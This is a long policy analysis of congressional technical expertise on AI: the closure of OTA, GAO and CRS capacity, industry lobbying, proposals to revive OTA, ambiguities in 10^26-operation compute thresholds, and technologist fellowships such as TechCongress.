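Republicans won the House in 1994 on a promise of smaller government, and Congress stopped funding OTA the next year. Ron Packard, a California Republican who chaired the subcommittee on Congress's own budget, conceded that OTA had "done a good job". But he said that the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, could do the same work. Critics had made similar points before OTA existed, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an article from the time of the closure.

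A more practical complaint was that OTA was slow. Its reports generally took 18 months or longer, and a Congress lasts only two years. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said that reports often came well after Congress had made its decisions. OTA's staff partly made up for this by giving briefings and writing shorter memoranda.

Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased. The main dispute was over its work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, claimed that at least one OTA division had put discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. Experts from the missile-defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the technical accuracy of an OTA study on missile defence. OTA's director had three analysts review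 the study, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage considered these reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence too.

Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later said that OTA had found and reported that the technology would not work as claimed. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, so OTA's scepticism looks sound. Even Heritage praised OTA's quality controls in the same paper.

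The rules for requesting studies probably made the distrust worse. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until January 1995, the year it closed, so every House committee chair who could request a study before then was a Democrat. A House Republican who wanted a study had to persuade one of them or go through the board.

The critics were right that a report is of little use if it arrives after the vote, and that an adviser whom one party distrusts will have trouble informing a debate, however good its work. Packard's argument about duplication was weaker, because GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002, seven years after OTA closed, and had published only 16 by April 2020.

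As an alternative to closing OTA, Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican, supported an amendment to cut the office's budget from $22 million to $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would harm CRS, and the final law left the proposal out.

### Fewer staff in the rest of Congress

The new House majority had also promised to cut committee staff by a third. Committee staff draft bills, question witnesses and run investigations. *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026) charts their numbers since 1977. The Brennan Center adds figures for the House Science Committee and for the two agencies that were supposed to take over OTA's work.

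| Staff | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All House committees | 1994 to 1995 | 1,947 to 1,258 (down 35%) |
| All House committees | 1994 to 2023 | 1,947 to 1,170 (down 40%) |
| House Science Committee | 1994 to 2016 | Down almost 45% |
| GAO | 1994 to 2015 | Down almost 35% |
| CRS | 1994 to 2015 | Down more than 27% |

Most of the staff losses on House committees happened in a single year, and no later majority reversed them. GAO and CRS were meant to absorb OTA's work, but Congress cut their staff too.

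Committee staff, unlike outside advisers, can use Congress's power to demand documents. Lenhart, who worked in Congress as a technologist, describes a House subcommittee's investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook that began in 2019. Over 16 months the subcommittee received almost 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, so legislators could learn more from a similar investigation than from another hearing.

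### The Government Accountability Office's technology team

GAO is now the closest substitute for OTA. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff. The team had 129 by 2022 and 157 by August 2023, more than OTA's limit of 143 employees. Between 2019 and 2022 it consulted 280 experts and produced 46 technology assessments and short explainers.

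But the team also audits federal science programmes and writes guides on topics such as estimating project costs. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service say that GAO's habits come from auditing and that its reports offer fewer policy options than OTA's did. Auditors usually check existing programmes, whereas a legislator considering a compute threshold wants to know what several untried rules would do. Kevin Kosar, a former CRS employee now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

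GAO's leadership is also a concern. The president nominates its head and the Senate confirms the choice, whereas a board of legislators chose OTA's director. GAO has had only an acting head since December 2025. The Contrarian's *The Senate Cannot Allow Partisanship at the GAO* objects to how the Trump administration is handling the succession.

### The Congressional Research Service and its trial of AI

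CRS works faster than GAO does or OTA did. Any member of Congress can make a request, and staff answer most requests within hours, days or weeks. In 2020 its roughly 320 analysts and lawyers covered every subject before Congress. CRS is well suited to explaining what an existing law allows, as it did for President Trump's order on frontier models, but it has no mandate to do long technology assessments.

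CRS also summarises bills and has fallen behind. Over two years, it tested whether six AI models could help, using about 1,000 bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House hearing in June 2026 that less than 3% of the results met CRS's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year for more specialised models and five data scientists and developers.

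This is weak evidence about the best current models. AI improved greatly during those two years, and CRS gave one figure for all six models, so nobody outside CRS can tell whether the later ones did better. A summary could also fail because it was unclear or irrelevant, even if it was accurate. CRS plans to test several newer products in the 2027 fiscal year.

Many congressional staff already use AI without waiting for the results. The day before the hearing, Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, said that "most staff" use it, after a summary of one of her amendments had included the words "Claude responded".

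### Advice from companies

AI companies know more about their models than anyone in Congress does, and they are eager to explain them. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than OTA's final budget, about $45 million in today's money. Only part of that total went on AI, because Meta and Google also lobby on many other subjects. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) reports that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 people.

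A company briefing can be accurate and still leave out whatever would hurt the company. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of Nvidia, which has excellent chip experts but earns its revenue from the sales that export rules restrict.

Congress has relied on such advice before and made an expensive mistake. Between 2005 and 2011 it spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors and cameras that Boeing built on the border. In 2007 Boeing told Congress that the system used "proven technology", though there were already signs of technical problems. The fence did not work properly, and the government cancelled it.

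Lobbyists for AI companies also bring legislators finished bills. One draft described by the Federation of American Scientists would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Existing state laws use the same numbers to define which risks a developer must report on and plan for, while the draft would use them to limit when the government can act. A legislator without independent advice could easily miss this difference and take the clause for routine.

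### Surveys of congressional staff

In a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff, 81% said access to high-quality, non-partisan expertise was "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that works with congressional offices, ran the survey three years before GAO set up its technology team, so satisfaction may have risen since.

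*Building a 21st Century Congress* (2019), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, suggests that more reports alone would not solve the problem. It used interviews, surveys and focus groups to gather the views of more than 140 people, including former members of Congress, current and former staff, scientists and lobbyists. The study concluded that Congress receives plenty of advice but lacks the people to absorb it. Much of the advice also comes from biased sources or is too dense for a busy aide to use.

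These findings support hiring more committee staff at least as much as they support a new OTA. But an agency has the advantage that both parties may trust it. The Brennan Center cites research in which even the most ideological staff trusted Congress's support agencies twice as much as they trusted outside groups that shared their views.

### Germany's office

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had a technology assessment office since 1990. According to Transformer, the office helped make Germany one of the first countries with a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. At about the same time, in May 2023, American senators held a hearing on AI whose best-known witness was OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

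The German study is good evidence against the complaint that such offices are too slow, at least for a first survey of a new technology. It is weaker evidence that advice changes policy. Politicians may understand what a technology does and still put their own companies first. Six months after the study, Germany's government joined France and Italy in opposing binding EU duties for all general-purpose models.

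### The 2026 proposal

On 29 October 2026, five members of the House introduced H.R. 10946, which would revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Jay Obernolte, who also introduced the FRONTIER Act, is the only Republican among the five. The lead sponsor, California Democrat Mark Takano, had introduced similar bills in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Thom Tillis, the Republican sponsor of the 2023 Senate version, later cast the only vote to keep the moratorium on state AI laws.

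The bill answers several of the old complaints, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes:

- Any member or committee could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to respond within 14 days.
- The board would still approve major assessments, and would have to balance requests from the two parties as far as practicable.
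- The director would publish a yearly count of requests by party.
- The office would coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating their work.
- It could bring in scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year, with rules on conflicts of interest.

The 14-day deadline would let the office comment on a bill before a vote. It could point out, for example, that a definition is based on parameter count when the sponsor meant training compute. But two weeks is too short to model the effects of several thresholds, and answering many quick questions could leave the office no time for longer studies.

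Balancing requests between the parties would not prevent another dispute like the one over missile defence, in which critics objected to OTA's findings. Heritage was most worried about work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed, and the bill would create much more of it. The bill's drafters accepted this risk in return for speed and direct access for the minority.

Some disagreement is also unavoidable because technology assessment involves value judgements. Analysts can estimate how many harmless models a lower compute threshold would cover, but whether regulating them is justified to catch one more dangerous model is a political question. An office that presented its answer to that question as a technical finding would deserve criticism. OTA's practice of setting out options without choosing between them is a sensible way to limit this problem.

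### The cost, and Congress's reluctance to pay it

The bill does not specify funding. The most recent request was $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. In 2020 GAO's budget was about $215,000 per employee, and at that rate $6 million would pay for 28 people. If each of the 535 members of Congress asked one question every three months, each employee would have to answer about 76 a year, in addition to working on any long studies.

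Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's who supports reviving OTA, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year. Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure each day in the third quarter of 2026. The sum is a tiny part of federal spending, and avoiding one mistake as expensive as Boeing's fence would save enough to fund the office for ten years.

Opponents of new spending reply that GAO, CRS and outside experts already provide enough advice, and that legislators are supposed to be generalists. The first argument was more convincing when Congress was expanding GAO's technology team. The second is reasonable, but generalists need specialists to consult. Building on GAO's team would cost less than creating a new agency. The Brennan Center proposed this in 2023, with a hub of about 100 experts inside GAO who would connect members with researchers and explain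 technical work to them. The hub could start sooner but would depend on GAO's leadership and budget.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it could restart the agency just by funding it and appointing a board. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to do so, but the final budget left the money out. Congress has also revived a defunded agency on a small budget before. It stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on how agencies work, the same year it defunded OTA, and revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

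Kosar points out that voters often think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more. Party leaders may also prefer weak committees. The Belfer Center suggests they may see larger committees as a threat to their authority, and Lenhart says the 1995 cuts shifted power to the Speaker.

A revived office would also need members of Congress who use it. The National Academy of Public Administration, which studied the question for Congress in 2019, did not recommend bringing OTA back, partly because it doubted Congress would sustain the office. It proposed strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small advisory office. Takano (2024) told a House subcommittee that Congress had strengthened GAO and CRS but had not added the advisory office. In *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argues that a new OTA will last only if members find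 it useful enough to keep using it.

Like the other pending bills, H.R. 10946 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat who expects to become Speaker that month, has promised that Congress will check the president, but Lenhart notes that Jeffries's list of priorities includes no plan to rebuild congressional staff. In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against such a panel to protect their committees' authority, according to a report cited by Lau and colleagues.

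## Technologists who work for legislators

An agency such as the Office of Technology Assessment is most useful to members of Congress whose own staff know what to ask it. AP reported that members' worries about AI at a House roundtable in April 2026 ranged from chatbots that handle government data to whether people were "engineering our own destruction". To turn such worries into law, someone has to find wording that developers can apply and courts can enforce. Some congressional offices have a technologist, a person with technical training who advises legislators, for this work.

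The American frontier laws and bills all cover models trained using more than 10^26 operations. A technologist who also understands statutes would have several questions about this clause, even though it looks precise.

### Which operations count

Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It also uses 1.5 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic training data, and 2 × 10^25 on an earlier version that it abandoned.

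| Operations counted | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Plus private synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Plus the abandoned version | 1.25 × 10^26 | Yes |

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act expressly include reinforcement learning. Including it doesn't affect this model's status but could decide the next model's. If the company kept pre-training the same and used ten times as much reinforcement learning, the total would be 2.7 × 10^26 with reinforcement learning and still 7 × 10^25 without it.

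None of these American texts mentions synthetic data. An engineer might see generating the data as part of making the model, while the company's lawyer could argue that it happened before the "original training run" and does not count. The amount in the example is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training compute for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, though it calls phi-4 an extreme case. The EU's method counts the compute used to generate synthetic data unless anyone can access the data, so a developer slightly above a threshold could get below it by publishing its data.

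The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, recommends leaving abandoned versions out of the count of training operations because the final model contains nothing from them. This is sensible if the count is meant to indicate what the model can do, but an abandoned run can still affect the company's legal status. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, even if it gives up a tenth of the way through. The US House text of the FRONTIER Act also covers a company that has "initiated" training, but it has no wording about intention, so a company that gave up early could argue that it never started training a frontier model because no model ever reached the threshold.

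To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and compute them again later. By the rule of thumb from the first section, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and repeating the whole first step adds two more. That would raise the example's pre-training total from 7 × 10^25 to 9.3 × 10^25 operations and, with reinforcement learning, put the model above the threshold. The EU and the Frontier Model Forum exclude these repeated operations from the count. The American texts don't mention them, so a company that took its total from chip records could get a higher figure than one that used the formula.

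Besides fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the FRONTIER Act counts any "other substantial modification", which it defines as a change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of its weights. Such changes may need no training. A company that resumed pre-training an old model, however, could claim that this was neither fine-tuning nor a substantial modification. A technologist would probably notice that the definition was written for another part of the bill.

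### Who does the counting

Developers calculate their own training compute, and the rules differ on how exact they must be. The EU allows a 30% margin of error, while the Frontier Model Forum has proposed allowing only approximations that change the total by less than 5%. The American laws and the FRONTIER Act set no margin.

Outsiders can seldom check how much compute was used to train a model. To estimate it, they need to know the size of the training data and how long training took. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all stopped disclosing both for their newest models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The EU's Joint Research Centre has published a study of how to verify declared and undeclared training runs in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. A legislator who wants a reliable count would also have to give an agency the power to demand the records.

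### Who is responsible after a modification

If one company releases an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the model's total training compute is above 10^26 operations, although neither company used that many.

The FRONTIER Act adds the computing used in the original training to that used in the later work, so the second company would probably be a frontier developer. But read literally, the clause could also cover a bank that fine-tunes a much larger open model with 10^22 operations. That fine-tuning would cost about $7,000 at Jack Clark's 2024 prices.

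California's definition also requires the developer itself to have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. This probably exempts the bank, but it may also exempt the second company, which did only a quarter of the work. In that case, a model above the threshold would have no frontier developer. A court could instead decide that the second company's total includes the original training.

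The EU's one-third rule would normally excuse both the bank and the second company, whose addition is 31% of the original. The European Commission chose a proportion instead of a fixed amount because training on the same extra data takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed limit would be stricter for companies that modify large models.

### Who may change the number

If tests showed that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a weapon, lawmakers might want to lower the threshold to that figure. The example model would then exceed the threshold under every counting method.

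Officials could not make this change under the FRONTIER Act. In California, they could only recommend it to legislators, starting in 2027, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update. A joint resolution normally needs the president's signature, so the president could veto the change.

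### Why so few people do this work

In most congressional offices, one staffer handles AI along with several other subjects. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is staffing up*, found that no House member appeared to have a personal office aide who worked only on AI. Technical knowledge usually comes from committee staff, who brief committee members. Each member's own aides then adapt the briefing to the member's priorities.

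Pay is the most obvious reason. AI companies can offer salaries and shares that Congress could not match, according to Transformer. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, tracks where people with new doctorates in AI go to work in the United States and Canada. In 2024, 63% went into industry, 32% stayed in academia and just under 2% went into government. The government group was nine people, up from two in 2021, and it covers much more than Congress. These figures are only a rough guide to the shortage, since people without doctorates can also raise technical questions such as whether synthetic data counts.

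Hiring rules reduce the supply further. About 55% of recent doctoral graduates in AI-related software fields at American universities are not US residents, and federal employers, including Congress, can hire few people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. The majority party also hires most committee staff, so a change of majority lets the other party choose most of the few AI experts in Congress.

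Many technologists who work for legislators stay only briefly. A typical fellowship lasts a year, and a summer placement may last ten weeks. Unless their offices keep them on, the fellows who arrived in January 2026 will leave at about the time the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have to reintroduce it.

Engineers and legislative aides also learn to value different things. *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018), an evaluation of a fellowship programme, reports one technologist's first impression that congressional staff were only pretending to work, because they spent their days in conversation. The technologist later understood that the staff were gathering competing views before advising a decision-maker. A year spent learning to do this does little for a research career, and an aide who spends a year learning to train models may lose touch with the people who decide which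 bills advance.

### The fellowships

TechCongress, a non-profit that Travis Moore founded after six years as a House aide, pays technologists to work in Congress for a year. It started with a class of two in 2016 and had placed 140 technologists by February 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*. The 2026 class has 15 or 16 people, depending on the source. Even if each worked for a different member of Congress, about 97% of members would have no one from the class.

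Not all of them are AI specialists either. Khan writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that TechCongress at first looked for people with scientific or technical degrees or experience, but has since accepted journalists, geneticists and economists. In 2026 it also sought people with experience in climate, space, criminal justice and digital government services. This breadth makes sense because Congress has to legislate on all these subjects, but it means that not all of the 140 placements have been people who could analyze a compute threshold in detail.

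Several other programmes bring expertise to Congress:

- The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies.
- The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much older scheme for scientists.
- The Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career staff who already work in Congress or the administration, through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. It also co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and visits to AI companies in San Francisco.
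- Stanford places graduate students with technical training in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks for ten weeks. Its second group had 12 fellows.

The Foundation for American Innovation's fellows already work in Congress and know how it operates, so its approach avoids one weakness of the others. But a training course cannot give an aide an engineer's experience of building a model.

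About two-thirds of TechCongress's fellows move on to public service or non-profits, according to Moore. Victoria Houed, who worked in the House Speaker's office, went on to shape AI policy at the Commerce Department. That department would enforce the FRONTIER Act, so careers like hers could help the government. They help Congress less, because it loses a fellow's expertise when the fellow leaves.

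### What the evaluation found

TechCongress's 2018 evaluation is the most detailed account of what such fellows do. Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of their supervisors (four Democrats and three Republicans), and asked the fellows which methods they had used.

| Method | Fellows who used it |
|---|---|
| Letters to agencies or companies | 7 of 10 |
| Preparing hearings | 6 |
| Meetings in the office | 5 |
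| Bills | 2 |
| Amendments | 1 |

Few of the fellows had worked on legislation, partly because half of the group were only about three months into their fellowship year. Fellows and supervisors found technical knowledge especially useful in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, where a fellow could tell whether a claim was realistic. One fellow noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required.

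A fellow with policy experience attributed their success to being "an activist more than a technologist", since an expert who can't break a problem into achievable steps is of little use to a legislator's office. Another clashed with two other fellows over an issue in his own specialty, and became more cautious about giving advice outside it.

The evaluation is weak evidence that fellows improve laws. Shorr wrote that it did not focus on judging performance or looking for weaknesses, and he put some possible improvements in a separate, confidential report. He did not compare the host offices with similar offices without fellows. Seven of the ten placements came about because of the member's committee assignments, so those offices already had a reason to work on technology.

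Technologists have changed bills in individual cases. Allison Jia, a Stanford fellow, worked on a Senate bill about how the federal government buys and uses AI. She objected to a definition, researched it and explained her reasons, and the committee's staff made the changes she wanted, according to Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy*. This is her own account, in an article by the institute that ran the programme. It shows that staff listened to her, but not that the better definition would lead to a better law.

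In a stronger study, researchers could assign fellows at random among the interested offices. Independent reviewers could then compare the offices' bills and amendments without knowing which offices had a fellow. The reviewers would still disagree about which laws were good, but they could at least count unclear definitions and missing powers.

### Legislators with technical training

A few legislators have this training themselves. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. His bill nevertheless has faulty cross-references and a threshold that officials can raise but not lower, so a technical education does not guarantee careful drafting.

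Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, is studying for a master's degree in computer science. MeriTalk reports that he guessed about 25 of the roughly 430 House members were paying serious attention to AI policy, and that he attributed the low number to the other members' lack of a technical background.

Alex Bores, a Democrat in New York's state assembly, is a former software engineer with a master's degree in computer science. He co-wrote the RAISE Act, whose original version covered distillation, which most frontier laws do not. It applied to a model distilled from a frontier model if the new model's own compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. At Clark's prices, that is about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the main threshold. The amended act dropped this clause, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so a small model that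 learns dangerous skills from a larger one is now outside the law.

Other members have to hire the expertise. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, announced in October 2026 that he would take on a fellow in January to work only on AI. Irwin reports that this appears to be the first time a House member has directly recruited someone to their personal staff solely for AI, and that others may follow. Moran does not sit on the committees that handle most AI legislation, so he has less help from their staff. Even without a specialist, he had introduced a bill that would have required developers to report security breaches like the Hugging Face intrusion, about a month before OpenAI disclosed it.

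### Who pays for the advice

Some critics object that technology fellowships are too often linked to the industry Congress is supposed to regulate. A funder can influence Congress without telling fellows what to say, by choosing applicants who already share its concerns or by deciding whom they meet during training. Understaffed offices may accept the free help without asking many questions.

Supporters can reply that members choose which fellows to take, supervise their work and can ignore their advice. TechCongress places people with both parties. Without fellows, members would also depend more on the companies. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 13% in 2017 to 37% in 2025, while academia's fell to 15%. However, a fellow works inside the office and may look neutral, while a witness openly represents an employer.

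Disclosing who funds the fellows would help, as would keeping fellows from working on bills that affect their funders. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute considers the fellowships broadly positive but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for people it "can just hire" itself. Permanent jobs would remove the outside funder and keep people longer, but Congress would have to pay enough to attract them.

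### Interests and ignorance

A more basic criticism is that Congress understands AI well enough and fails to act because powerful interests disagree. Beyer's explanation partly supports this. He doubted that Congress could agree on a framework for AI when it had failed on climate change, immigration and Social Security, issues already familiar to its members.

Bores's 2026 campaign for Congress is the clearest example of a legislator with technical knowledge facing organised opposition. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent $7.6 million against him, according to AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). NewsGhana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate* quotes Bores as saying that he was the first target because he understood the technology and opponents could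 not dismiss him as ignorant. Leading the Future says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. It had opposed his original RAISE Act and accepted the amended one.

Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting Bores, so his loss does not prove that the industry's money defeated him. Across 35 elections, AI-related groups had spent over $50 million by late June with little success, according to Fortune (2026).

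A technologist cannot overcome a lobby's political power, and some offices keep fellows away from the most heavily lobbied subjects. One supervisor Shorr interviewed had a firm policy against giving fellows politically charged work. But companies can also take advantage of what legislators don't know. A lobbyist might propose removing synthetic data from a definition and call it a technical correction, and a legislator might agree without realizing that the law would no longer cover some models. A technologist can explain the effect of the change before the legislator decides whether to accept it.
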